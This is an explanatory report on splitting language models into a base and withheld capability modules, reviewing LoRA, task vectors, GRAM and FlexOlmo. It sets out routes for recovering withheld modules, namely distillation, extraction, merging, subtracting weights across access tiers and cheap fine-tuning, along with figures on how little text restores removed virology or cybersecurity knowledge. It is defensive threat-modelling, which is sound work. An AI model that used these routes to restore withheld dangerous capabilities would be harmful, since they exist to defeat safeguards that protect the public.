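# Security risks of distributing AI capability modules that can be recombined

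## How a model can be split into a base and optional modules

A large language model generates text by passing its input through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a big model has hundreds of billions of them. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting each one slightly in the direction that improves the model's predictions of its training text. Developers usually treat the finished weights as one block, so anyone who can use the model can use everything it has learned.

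A developer can divide a model's weights into a base and optional capability modules. Every user gets the base, which has general abilities such as writing and ordinary programming. Some users also get modules, each a separable set of weights that adds one capability when attached to the base. An access tier is a level of permission that determines which modules a user may use, and a module outside a user's tier is withheld from that user. The security question is whether people can rebuild a withheld module, or something just as useful, from whatever they can still access.

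### Why developers want to divide a model

A safety system that sees only the text of a request has to guess whether a model should answer when the wording doesn't settle it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens with an example much like asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, but so might someone who hopes to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect. As a result, the system turns away legitimate users and answers bad actors who have split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about computer security, where knowledge that helps people secure systems also helps others break into them. Its remedy is the principle of least privilege, borrowed from ordinary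 security practice, under which each user gets only the permissions their task requires.

The cleanest way to apply that principle to a language model is data filtering, which means training a separate model for each group of users and leaving out the sensitive material that group should not have. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models the gold standard, since a model that never saw the material has little of it for anyone to extract. But this approach is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the number of models grows quickly with the number of sensitive subjects. Four subjects, each either allowed or not, make sixteen combinations, which would take sixteen separate models but only four modules.

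Most cheaper substitutes leave the knowledge in the model. A developer can train a model to refuse or filter its outputs, but the weights still hold the capability. Unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Exact methods retrain the model without that data, which brings back the cost of training. Approximate methods adjust the trained weights instead, but Roland and colleagues warn that a little further training on a few examples can quickly reverse the unlearning.

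One way to split a model is to train a base on filtered data and then train a small add-on for each sensitive subject. This costs little to serve, but Roland and colleagues doubt that the usual kind of add-on can hold everything a model would learn about a subject during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Their own system, GRAM, is the clearest current design, and it builds the modules in during pretraining. Wybitul had earlier sketched a model whose expert modules switch on when a question calls for them, at which point an outside mechanism checks whether the user is authorized. Wybitul presents the scheme as theoretical and argues that evading the check would be self-defeating, because a user who kept the virology module from switching on would also lose access to its virology knowledge. That argument seems right for a user who tries to keep the module from switching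 on, but it doesn't address one who tries to copy it.

### Fine-tuning and the LoRA adapter

Most modules begin with fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight, so it produces a second model as large as the first. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) addressed this problem for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, for which a separate full copy for each task was prohibitively expensive.

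Their solution depends on how a model stores its weights, which is mostly in large rectangular grids, or matrices. A layer takes a list of numbers *x* and multiplies it by a matrix *W₀*. LoRA freezes *W₀* and trains a correction to it, which it writes as the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. The layer then computes

*h = W₀x + BAx*

If *W₀* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r* is the rank of the adapter, and the developer sets it far below *d* and *k*. *B* starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training changes *B*. The method assumes that adapting a model to a new task takes a fairly simple change to its weights, one that a low-rank product can express.

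For a *d* × *k* matrix, an adapter of rank *r* has *r* × (*d* + *k*) entries. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this formula with 4,096 as its example dimension. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a typical size, has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × 8,192, or 131,072 entries, about 0.8% of the full matrix. For a square matrix the share is 2*r*/*d*, so at a fixed rank it shrinks as models get wider.

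For a whole model, the share can be below 0.8%, because a developer may use a lower rank and leave many matrices without an adapter. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They calculated that a hundred customized versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, including the base, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. A server can keep the base in memory and swap adapters as requests come in.

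The small size that makes such a module convenient for its developer also makes it easy to steal. A 35-megabyte file copies in seconds, fits on any phone, and would not stand out in the traffic on a busy network. People already share adapters routinely, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing public stock of ready-made ones on sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. A thief would still need the base model, because an adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights and does nothing alone.

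### The task vector

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave a name to the change that fine-tuning makes. Write *θ*<sub>pre</sub> for all the weights of the starting model and *θ*<sub>ft</sub> for the same weights after fine-tuning. The task vector is the difference, entry by entry:

*τ = θ*<sub>ft</sub> *− θ*<sub>pre</sub>

Adding *τ* to the starting model reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. *τ* can also be added to any other model with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and matrix sizes, and a scaling factor can make the change stronger or weaker. Only testing can show whether the resulting model works well.

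A LoRA adapter is a compact form of a task vector. Merging the adapter into the base model and then subtracting the base weights leaves the adapter's update, *BA*. A task vector from full fine-tuning has as many entries as the model itself, but in principle it also turns the base into the specialized model when added to it. A developer can therefore release a module without making a separate file for it, because anyone who has two complete models, one with the capability and one without, can obtain the module by subtracting one set of weights from the other.

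### Four routes to a withheld module

Merging combines separately trained weights by arithmetic, without further training. Crisostomi (2026) explains in *Model Merging* that two networks trained from different random starting points may do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated numbers, whereas models fine-tuned from one base mostly keep its arrangement. Modules made for the same base have this shared origin by design.

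In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, distinguishes black-box distillation, which uses only the teacher's inputs and outputs, from white-box distillation, which also uses the teacher's internal activity. Outsiders can only query a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, so they can use only black-box distillation.

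Extraction is the broadest term, and covers copying a model or module, or recovering its training data, from what a user can observe. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "model extraction" for attempts to learn a model's architecture and weights by sending it queries. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also includes distillation, as do the US cyber agencies in a September 2026 warning reported by the news site MeriTalk.

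Weight comparison requires no queries. Someone who has the weights of two versions of a model subtracts one from the other and studies the difference. Hu and colleagues use the same arithmetic for a benign purpose. A server that has merged an adapter into the base model can subtract it to recover the base, then add a different adapter.

### What a user may hold

Which of these routes a user can take depends on what they start with. The table covers the case where the split works as intended, so that the sensitive capability is only in the module. It shows which routes are possible in principle, without estimates of how well they work.

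| What the user holds | Merging | Distillation | Extraction | Weight comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the base only | Closed | Reaches the base only | Reaches the base only | Closed |
| Queries to a module | Closed | Open: copies the capability | Open: may reveal facts about the weights, or pieces of training data | Closed |
| Base weights only | Open only with modules from other sources | Reaches the base only | Reaches only the base's training data | Closed: nothing to subtract |
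| Weights of two tiers, with and without the module | Open | Open | Open for the module's training data | Open: the difference is the module |
| A leaked module | Open, given the matching base | Open, given the matching base | Open for the module's training data | Unnecessary |

Someone who can only query the base is in the weakest position, provided the base really lacks the capability. Under the vetted-access programs that providers run today, approved users can query a module, while a person without approval can get its outputs only through someone else's account or saved outputs. Services also differ in how much a query reveals. NIST points out that some return only text, while others add the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, which are much more informative.

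In the row for two tiers, anyone with the upper tier's weights can already run the module, but the capability is spread through a complete model. Comparing the two tiers lets the holder separate that capability from the rest of the model, then store it and pass it on by itself.

The main distinction in the table is between querying a model and controlling its weights. NIST defines model control as the ability to change a model's weights, and it includes some hosted services because they let customers fine-tune a model they never see. A provider can monitor queries, limit them and close an account. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Release* that people who run a model on their own machines escape most monitoring and can fine-tune it without restriction. They estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end processors, which cost about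 $200,000 before servers. Using a small module does not reduce that cost, because the base model has to run as well.

Developers also can't recall weights once they have shared them. An open-weight release publishes a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can remove any safeguards included in the release. A developer can't take back a module sent to a single approved laboratory either, so the module's secrecy then depends on how well the laboratory protects its files.

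### The module, the capability and the data

Someone trying to recover a withheld module may want its exact weights, an equivalent capability, or the data used to train it. Obtaining one does not necessarily provide the others, and each kind of loss harms different people.

Exact weights come from a leaked file or from weight comparison. Queries alone can't identify them, and *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why for ReLU networks, a common type whose neurons pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying everything that feeds into one neuron by ten and dividing that neuron's outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's behavior unchanged, as does changing the order of the neurons. Many networks with different weights therefore give identical answers to every query, and queries can at most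 narrow the weights down to that group.

Jagielski and colleagues then define less demanding goals. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the original on every input. A high-fidelity copy matches the original's output as often as possible on a chosen range of inputs, including inputs the original gets wrong. A task-accurate copy gets the right answer about as often as the original, or more often, and they rank this goal as the easiest.

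Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, for some networks, making a functionally equivalent copy takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width. They separately prove that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard when the weights of both are known. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. NIST slightly misstates this second result, reporting that extracting an equivalent model is NP-hard. Both results concern the worst case, so neither gives a developer any reason to assume that a particular module is hard to copy.

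These obstacles matter less for misuse than they may seem to, because someone who wants to use a capability needs accuracy on the task and does not need to reproduce the original's errors. A copied virology module that happened to correct the original's mistakes would be more useful to that person, even though it would be a less faithful copy. A company protecting its intellectual property may care a great deal about the exact weights, while a government worried about pathogens should care almost entirely about the capability. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to fully recover the weights of models with billions of them, but they treat copying a model's behavior through queries as a present danger. Their judgment about weights concerns whole models and may not apply to small modules.

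Models memorize parts of their training data, and Zhao and colleagues note that rare or oddly formatted passages are the most exposed. Recovering a page does little harm if the module was trained on published papers, but if it was trained on patient records or a company's private code, the leak of a single page may itself be the harm, even if the person who recovers it gains no new capability. The data and the model also need different defenses. Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single training record, but NIST stresses that it gives no guarantee against copying the model.

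### Learning a capability afresh

Anyone who holds the base weights can also fine-tune them on public papers, textbooks or code about the subject, without using the module. If they do it well, they get some version of the withheld capability. They haven't reconstructed the module, since they could have done the same if the developer had never built one.

No access scheme can rule out someone training a base model to recover a capability that was left out of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends data filtering because it makes a capability harder to teach back to a model. Roland and colleagues likewise expect that someone with substantially more data or computing power can partly recover a capability even from a filtered model. Such a person is limited by the public literature, the quality of the base, and their own skill and budget.

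In a third case, which is easy to confuse with the other two, the split has failed because the base still has a capability it was supposed to lack. A small amount of fine-tuning can restore that capability much faster than a model that had never seen the material could learn it. Evaluators can test for this by using the same small dataset to fine-tune a base trained without the sensitive material, then comparing the two models' performance.

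Any attack on a module should therefore be compared with training for the same capability from public sources. If copying the module through queries costs as much as training on public papers and the copy works no better, the attacker has gained nothing from the module, and withholding it would not have kept the capability from them. If the copy is much cheaper or much better, the module has leaked something of value. When a module depends on data that outsiders don't have, such as unpublished laboratory results, public sources offer no equivalent, so attackers have more reason to target the module, its outputs and its training files.

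## GRAM: modules for sensitive knowledge built in during pretraining

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, trains a base and its capability modules together in one pretraining run. The software company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic and published it in July 2026. Splitting a model this way protects a sensitive capability only if the base really lacks it. The GRAM experiments test this by measuring how well the base handles a sensitive subject without its module, and how much of that ability a little fine-tuning can restore.

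### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, each batch of text yields a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change to each weight that would improve the model's predictions. All the weights then shift a little, so knowledge of any one subject spreads through the whole model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposed blocking some of these changes. The developer labels the training text and decides in advance which weights the text under each label can change. If virology text can change only one small block of weights, deleting that block later should remove the model's knowledge of virology.

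Labels never cover all the text on a subject, and the method's main advantage is that it tolerates these gaps. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined what a model learned from the word "California" to a single number in its internal state. Oregon, Texas and Florida became associated with the same number, although no rule assigned them to it. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once a block of weights starts to specialize in a subject, it also improves predictions on related unlabeled text. That leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less about the subject.

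In the early version, Cloud and colleagues deleted a virology block from a model with 700 million parameters (weights). The deletion worsened the model's predictions slightly more on general text than on virology, and they needed a short round of extra training to repair the model.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) got cleaner results with a refined version that confined biology to a removable block in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After they deleted the block, it took 92 million tokens (words or parts of words) of fine-tuning on biology text before the model predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model did. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 or 92 million, depending on how strict the filter was. A model treated with RMU, an approximate unlearning method, needed only 13 million. Removal by routing was therefore about as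 durable as filtering the articles out of the training data, though training was roughly 5% less efficient.

### One core and a module for each subject

GRAM extends this from one removable block to several. A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between words, and an MLP block, which processes the result at each word separately. Roland and colleagues leave attention shared and widen the MLP blocks. Every layer keeps one large core MLP and gains a small extra MLP for each sensitive subject. The block then computes

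*h*<sub>out</sub> = *m*<sub>1</sub>*E*<sub>1</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>) + *m*<sub>2</sub>*E*<sub>2</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>) + … + *m*<sub>N</sub>*E*<sub>N</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>in</sub> is the block's input, *E*<sub>1</sub> is the core MLP, and *E*<sub>2</sub> to *E*<sub>N</sub> are the small MLPs. Each *m* is a switch set to 1 or 0, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is always 1. The virology module consists of the small virology MLPs, one from each layer. In the 800-million-parameter model, it has 49.2 million weights, which would take up about 98 megabytes at two bytes each.

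In GRAM, the label on the text determines which module is active during training, and the provider chooses afterwards. GRAM has no router, unlike the many large models that contain blocks called experts and use a learned router to pick some of them for each token.

Two rules govern the learning:

- On general text, the core makes the predictions and learns from them. In a fraction of batches, a randomly chosen module also joins in and learns, so that the core works well whichever modules are on later.
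- On sensitive text, the core and the matching module predict together. The module always learns, but the core learns only some of the time.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the strictest form of the second rule, in which the general weights (the core) stay frozen whenever the model trains on virology. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, however, the core also learned from about half of the sensitive batches. This exposure affects how easily fine-tuning can restore the sensitive knowledge.

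To serve a user, the provider switches on the modules in that user's access tier and ablates the rest. The remaining capabilities form the user's capability profile. For a hosted model, this means changing a few switches. For an open-weight release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules before publishing. A switch can also take a value between 0 and 1. Roland and colleagues found that as they gradually turned a module up, performance on its subject rose steadily while performance on general text stayed flat.

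### What the compute ratio measures

A language model's loss is a score for its predictions, and it is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. To convert loss into training effort, Roland and colleagues train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data as a reference. They measure its loss on each subject about a hundred times during training and fit a smooth curve to the points. For any other model, they find the step at which the reference model had the same loss.

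compute ratio = (steps at which the reference reaches the other model's loss) ÷ (steps in the reference's full training)

They read both step counts off the fitted curve, so errors in the fit largely cancel. If the reference trained for 10,000 steps and another model predicts a subject as well as the reference did at step 6,100, the other model's compute ratio on that subject is 0.61. The ratio is above 1 if the other model beats the fully trained reference.

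The first experiment used two million machine-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics got modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. With only the alien module on, GRAM scored 0.99 on alien stories, the same as a model trained on filtered data that included alien stories but not deadline stories. On deadline stories, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model scored 0.65.

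In one sample prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside his home. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. Without the module, it had Samuel look out and see tiny robots working in the fields.

Predicting a deadline story mostly takes ordinary English, which a model can learn from the other stories. The filtered model reached 0.65 without training on any deadline stories, so 0.65, rather than zero, is the sensible benchmark for complete removal. GRAM's ratio of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that the model kept 61% of some skill. It also doesn't show that GRAM removed more than filtering did, because GRAM's score on general stories was a little lower too. The project page of Roland and colleagues lists 0.93 for GRAM and 0.97 for filtering in the same comparison.

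Ratios also magnify small differences in loss, because loss falls more slowly as training goes on. As a hypothetical example, if loss were inversely proportional to the tenth root of the number of steps, a ratio of 0.5 would correspond to a loss only about 7% higher.

The story experiments also show why the core learns from sensitive text at all. When Roland and colleagues froze the core on every batch of sensitive text, the average score was 0.88 on retained topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When they never froze it, the scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89. Letting the core learn more from this text improves scores on retained topics but weakens the separation, so developers have to trade one against the other. Adding modules did less harm. With twenty topics instead of four and the same amount of training, scores on retained topics stayed near 0.9 and scores on removed ones rose only modestly.

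### Four real subjects

The main experiment trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects. These were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for a company's private codebase. The general papers served as a control, because without them a module might have scored well by learning the general style of scientific papers.

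Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three main alternatives. For data filtering, they trained five separate models, one on general text alone and four that each added one sensitive subject. For LoRA, they trained a base model on general text, froze it, and fitted an adapter for each subject. Each adapter had as many weights as a GRAM module. The third alternative, MaxEnt, is an approximate unlearning method that further trains a model already trained on everything. It trains the model to spread its probability evenly over possible next tokens in sensitive text, while trying to preserve its other predictions.

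The table gives compute ratios averaged over five profiles, one with no sensitive subject and four with one each. The last column gives the ratios for the removed subjects after a small amount of fine-tuning on them.

| Method | General text | Retained subjects | Removed subjects | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM (one model) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
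| LoRA adapters (one base) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt (five models) | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Before fine-tuning, MaxEnt unlearning appears to remove the knowledge best. Fine-tuning then raises its score from 0.46 to 0.91, close to that of a model trained on all the data, because the unlearning had suppressed the knowledge without deleting it. GRAM, LoRA and filtering all score far lower after fine-tuning.

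GRAM removed sensitive knowledge as well as data filtering did, with a fifth of the training compute. It also did better than filtering on the subjects it retained. Roland and colleagues attribute this to GRAM learning from related subjects, since each filtered model saw only one subject. The comparison isn't quite even, because they also trained GRAM on sensitive text at three or four times its natural share.

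LoRA did at least as well as GRAM on every removal measure, which counts against the argument that adapters can't hold what a model learns during pretraining. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their test favored adapters, because each subject had little text and the models trained on it only once. In an earlier abstract, when they called the method GR-MoE and had scaled it only to 2 billion parameters, they presented it as better than LoRA at preserving capabilities. The final paper treats the two as comparable in the main setting and bases its claim that GRAM is better on two narrower experiments, one on combining modules and one on missing labels.

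The sensitive subjects were much harder to remove than the programming language Lisp, a difference the averages do not show. In the profile that keeps virology, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. LoRA showed the same pattern, at 0.10, 0.60 and 0.72. Lisp differs from the mainstream languages in the general data, so a model that was not trained on it predicts it badly, whereas cybersecurity papers share much of their content with ordinary computing. If these figures hold across profiles, the overall average of 0.54 implies about 0.69 for removed virology.

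### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data along with model size. According to the paper, these runs kept virology and removed the other three subjects, although the project page describes the result as a growing loss of virology knowledge. The page's own numbers confirm the paper's description: 0.07, 0.65 and 0.76 average 0.49, the figure on its chart for the 800-million-parameter model. Neither the paper nor the page reports how the removal of virology itself changes with model size.

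| Parameters | Removed subjects, filtering | Removed subjects, GRAM | After fine-tuning, filtering | After fine-tuning, GRAM | Fine-tuning text as a share of the subject's training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 22% |
| 400 million | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 2.6% |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.3% |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2% |

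GRAM's results stay close to those of filtering throughout, and removal gets relatively stronger as models grow. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific knowledge, which they can't get from other text. The results for the two largest sizes come from a single run each.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the same trend when they filtered medical text out of the training data for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing whole documents set the model back in medicine as much as cutting its training compute thirtyfold, and removing individual medical tokens set it back as much as a cut of about 7,000-fold. Those effects are far bigger than any in the GRAM scaling runs. Rathi and Radford calculated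 theirs differently, by comparing models of several sizes, but their reference models were also probably trained on much more text about the removed subject, which would make the loss from filtering larger.

A falling ratio also does not necessarily mean that capability is falling, because each model is compared with an ordinary model of the same size, which also improves as size increases. Roland and colleagues point out in their blog post that bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Someone who wants help with a dangerous task cares about the absolute level, so a large base with its modules deleted could be more useful to them than a small model with nothing removed.

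### Switching on several modules

Some users need modules for more than one sensitive subject. GRAM was trained with at most one module active on any labeled batch, so Roland and colleagues tested it with all four on at once. Performance dropped slightly, with the virology score falling from 0.985 to 0.95 and the general text score from 0.96 to 0.90. Cybersecurity and nuclear physics scored about 0.95.

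LoRA adapters did much worse. Adding all four to the base lowered the virology score from 0.95 to 0.78 and the general text score from 0.95 to 0.76. Each adapter was trained alone on a frozen base. GRAM's core and modules were trained together, and the core regularly ran with modules unrelated to the text. This may explain the difference, although Roland and colleagues say they have no clear explanation. The shape of the module is probably not the cause, because results for single subjects barely changed when they gave GRAM modules the form of LoRA adapters in a 100-million-parameter test.

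Because the modules combine easily, a provider doesn't have to train a separate model for every set of subjects. This also weakens control over modules distributed as files, since people who hold different modules from the same training run could expect them to work together. The experiment covers only modules from one run, used by their developer, so it provides little evidence about merging weights from different sources.

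### When half the labels are missing

Nobody can label a web-sized training set perfectly, and an unlabeled virology paper goes into the general data. Roland and colleagues simulated this with 400-million-parameter models by removing half the labels. They treated unlabeled text as general for filtering and LoRA. For GRAM, they switched on every module and updated all the weights when training on that text.

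With all modules removed, GRAM scored 0.60 on the sensitive subjects, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. The likely reason is that modules already specialized on labeled text also absorbed much of the unlabeled text. Shilov and colleagues measured this absorption directly in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. When they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled, the English part of the model learned about as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model learns from one million.

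Fine-tuning reduced GRAM's lead over filtering, raising GRAM's score from 0.60 to 0.76 while filtering stayed at 0.85, presumably because the filtered model had already learned the subjects from the unlabeled half and a little more text added nothing. Roland and colleagues also had to shrink the modules to get good results in this test. They removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier is most likely to miss sensitive material in unusual places, such as a protocol in a forum thread. Absorption may work less well on text that looks unlike the labeled examples.

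### The fine-tuning test

To test whether removal lasts, Roland and colleagues simulated an attacker who has some text on the removed subject and the model's weights, but not the module's. They fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences per subject and recorded the best loss it reached. The sequences for each subject contained about half a million tokens, or about 1.3% of the text that the 800-million-parameter model's module had learned from. GRAM's average rose from 0.54 to 0.63 and filtering's from 0.53 to 0.58.

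The paper describes GRAM as about as resistant as filtering, which is roughly fair, but the gap between them after fine-tuning is larger than the error margins. The core's exposure to sensitive text would explain this gap. In the story experiments, models whose core had always learned from sensitive text reached 0.97 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.78 for models whose core never had. A developer who expects attackers to obtain the base weights would have reason to choose a stricter setting than the main experiment's, or to use adapters on a base trained on filtered data.

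Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary, and the budget is tiny. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work by O'Brien and colleagues in which undoing the filtering of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model took up to 305 million tokens, nearly 600 times that budget. They estimate that this would now cost less than $100, provided the attacker has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, and restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 in computing time.

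The amount of text needed to restore filtered knowledge varies widely between studies. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on data from which the most medical documents had been removed. Training it on about 0.1 million tokens of medical papers then brought it level with an unfiltered model. They raised that amount to 2.09 million tokens by also pushing the model away from medical text at intervals during pretraining. The unfiltered model had not trained on the medical papers used for the test either, so some of the quick recovery probably came from learning the style of research papers. Half a million tokens would have been more than enough to undo plain filtering in their set-up, but that is under 1% of what Shilov and colleagues needed for biology.

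The GRAM results therefore don't show how much training full recovery would take. Roland and colleagues fixed the amount of text and measured how far the model got, without continuing until it matched the reference. Using the same sample at every size also overstates the larger models' resistance to recovery, as the last column of the scaling table shows. Half a million tokens was over a fifth of what the smallest model's module had learned from, and restored the removed subjects completely, but it was only a five-hundredth for the largest model. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this shrinking share is one reason the larger models recovered less.

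### Attacks that nobody tried on GRAM

Fine-tuning is the only recovery attack in the paper and its fourteen appendices. Roland and colleagues did not test merging, distillation, leaked modules or comparison between access tiers.

Switching on several GRAM modules at once shows that parts from one training run work together, but not whether an outsider could improve a stripped base by merging in weights from elsewhere. In the experiment with adjustable modules, the virology module at full strength brought the model back to 0.98. Anyone with the core weights and a stolen copy of the module would have the same network. GRAM stores its modules as ordinary weights, with no secret key like the one in tiered language models, so protection depends entirely on keeping the module file secure.

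Cross-tier comparison would be simple if a developer released two tiers of one GRAM model without further training. Their core weights would be identical, and the weights present in only one tier would be the module. For distillation, there is no direct or indirect evidence. No experiment has trained a stripped base on the outputs of the same model with its module on, so it remains unknown whether a model learns the subject faster from those outputs than from public papers.

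### Entangled knowledge

Some sensitive knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge by any method. Cloud and colleagues use biology as an example because much of what a person would need to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Removing all of it would ruin the model for biologists, but removing only the openly weapon-related part might leave enough for the model to work out the rest. The researchers hope routing can balance safety and usefulness better than filtering, but they accept that removing one capability may unavoidably damage related ones.

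The GRAM results already include mild cases of this. With the module for stories about bygone eras removed, the model scored 0.90 on those stories. A model that never trained on them also scored 0.90, so a model can learn nearly everything it needs to predict them from other stories. Removing a module doesn't remove what the model learned from the general data. Cybersecurity, at 0.76, may be a more serious case of the same kind.

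In a related design, described in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own small selection of removable neurons. Facts found in only one article were mostly stored in that article's neurons, while facts repeated across articles were stored in the shared part of the model and remained available when the article's neurons were off. The design is therefore better suited to deleting one publisher's article than to controlling access to dangerous knowledge, which usually appears in many documents that the developer would have to group as one source. Ghosal and colleagues grouped the Harry Potter books this way, and the removal withstood retraining that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps. Their shared weights learn from every document,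 whereas GRAM can stop the core from learning from sensitive text.

Users can also supply missing knowledge by putting it in the prompt. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether removal would still help once models can learn from the prompt or work out what they lack. A reply said that a provider could monitor what users paste into a hosted model, and that having to supply large amounts of virology at least makes misuse take more effort. Monitoring doesn't work for an open-weight release, because no provider sees the prompts.

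### From prediction loss to a working product

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM only on next-token prediction, not with exams, laboratory questions or hacking exercises. Prediction loss usually tracks performance on practical tasks, but a model might predict virology papers poorly and still get right the few facts that matter for misuse. When they checked several sentences word by word, they found that removing a module made specialist terms such as "latency" and "fission" harder to predict while leaving ordinary words almost unaffected. This is encouraging, but they chose the sentences to illustrate the effect.

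Rathi and Radford did test practical performance for plain filtering. After instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to answer questions, their 1.8-billion-parameter filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. The models trained with token-level filtering also answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. The effect of filtering can therefore survive at least one kind of post-training.

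It is unknown whether the separation between GRAM's core and its modules would survive post-training. Roland and colleagues say that post-training could either strengthen or erode that separation. Unlike with filtering, a developer using GRAM would have to decide which modules are on during post-training and which weights may change. If the core learns from answers that draw on the virology module, some of that knowledge could move into the core, which every user gets.

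Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production Claude model and says it is "not sure it ever will be." One engineering difficulty is that large training runs add up gradients from many small batches before changing the weights, and GRAM has to keep each module's share separate. In a 200-million-parameter comparison, GRAM's score on the retained subject was 0.75 when the shares were separated crudely and 1.11 when they were separated precisely. The 5-billion-parameter run switched to the precise version without adjusting another setting to match, and its virology score rose to 1.51, well above what Roland and colleagues had intended.

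## FlexOlmo: expert modules trained on private data and shared as weights

GRAM's base and modules train together in one run, so one developer must hold all the training text. Hospitals, banks and government agencies often have useful text that they can't give to anyone. FlexOlmo, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released with several universities in July 2025, lets each data owner train a capability module privately and share only its weights. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for the system: nobody should need access to all the data, and deleting a module should remove all influence of its data from the combined model.

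FlexOlmo's modules come from separate training runs, so it provides evidence about whether separately trained modules work together, which GRAM could not. Because the owners share their modules' weights, Shi and colleagues also had to ask how much private text those weights reveal.

### Training experts around a shared public model

FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, in which a router at each layer scores several MLP blocks (the experts) for each token and uses only the highest scorers. One expert comes from a public model, which serves as the base. Each of the others is part of one owner's module. The layer computes

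*y* = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>*M*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)

where *x* is the input, *M*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share that the router gives it. The sum covers only the experts that the router picked.

Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data. Shi and colleagues found that experts trained in isolation drift too far apart to combine well, so they used the public model as a fixed reference point:

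1. Ai2 trains a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text and gives every owner a copy.
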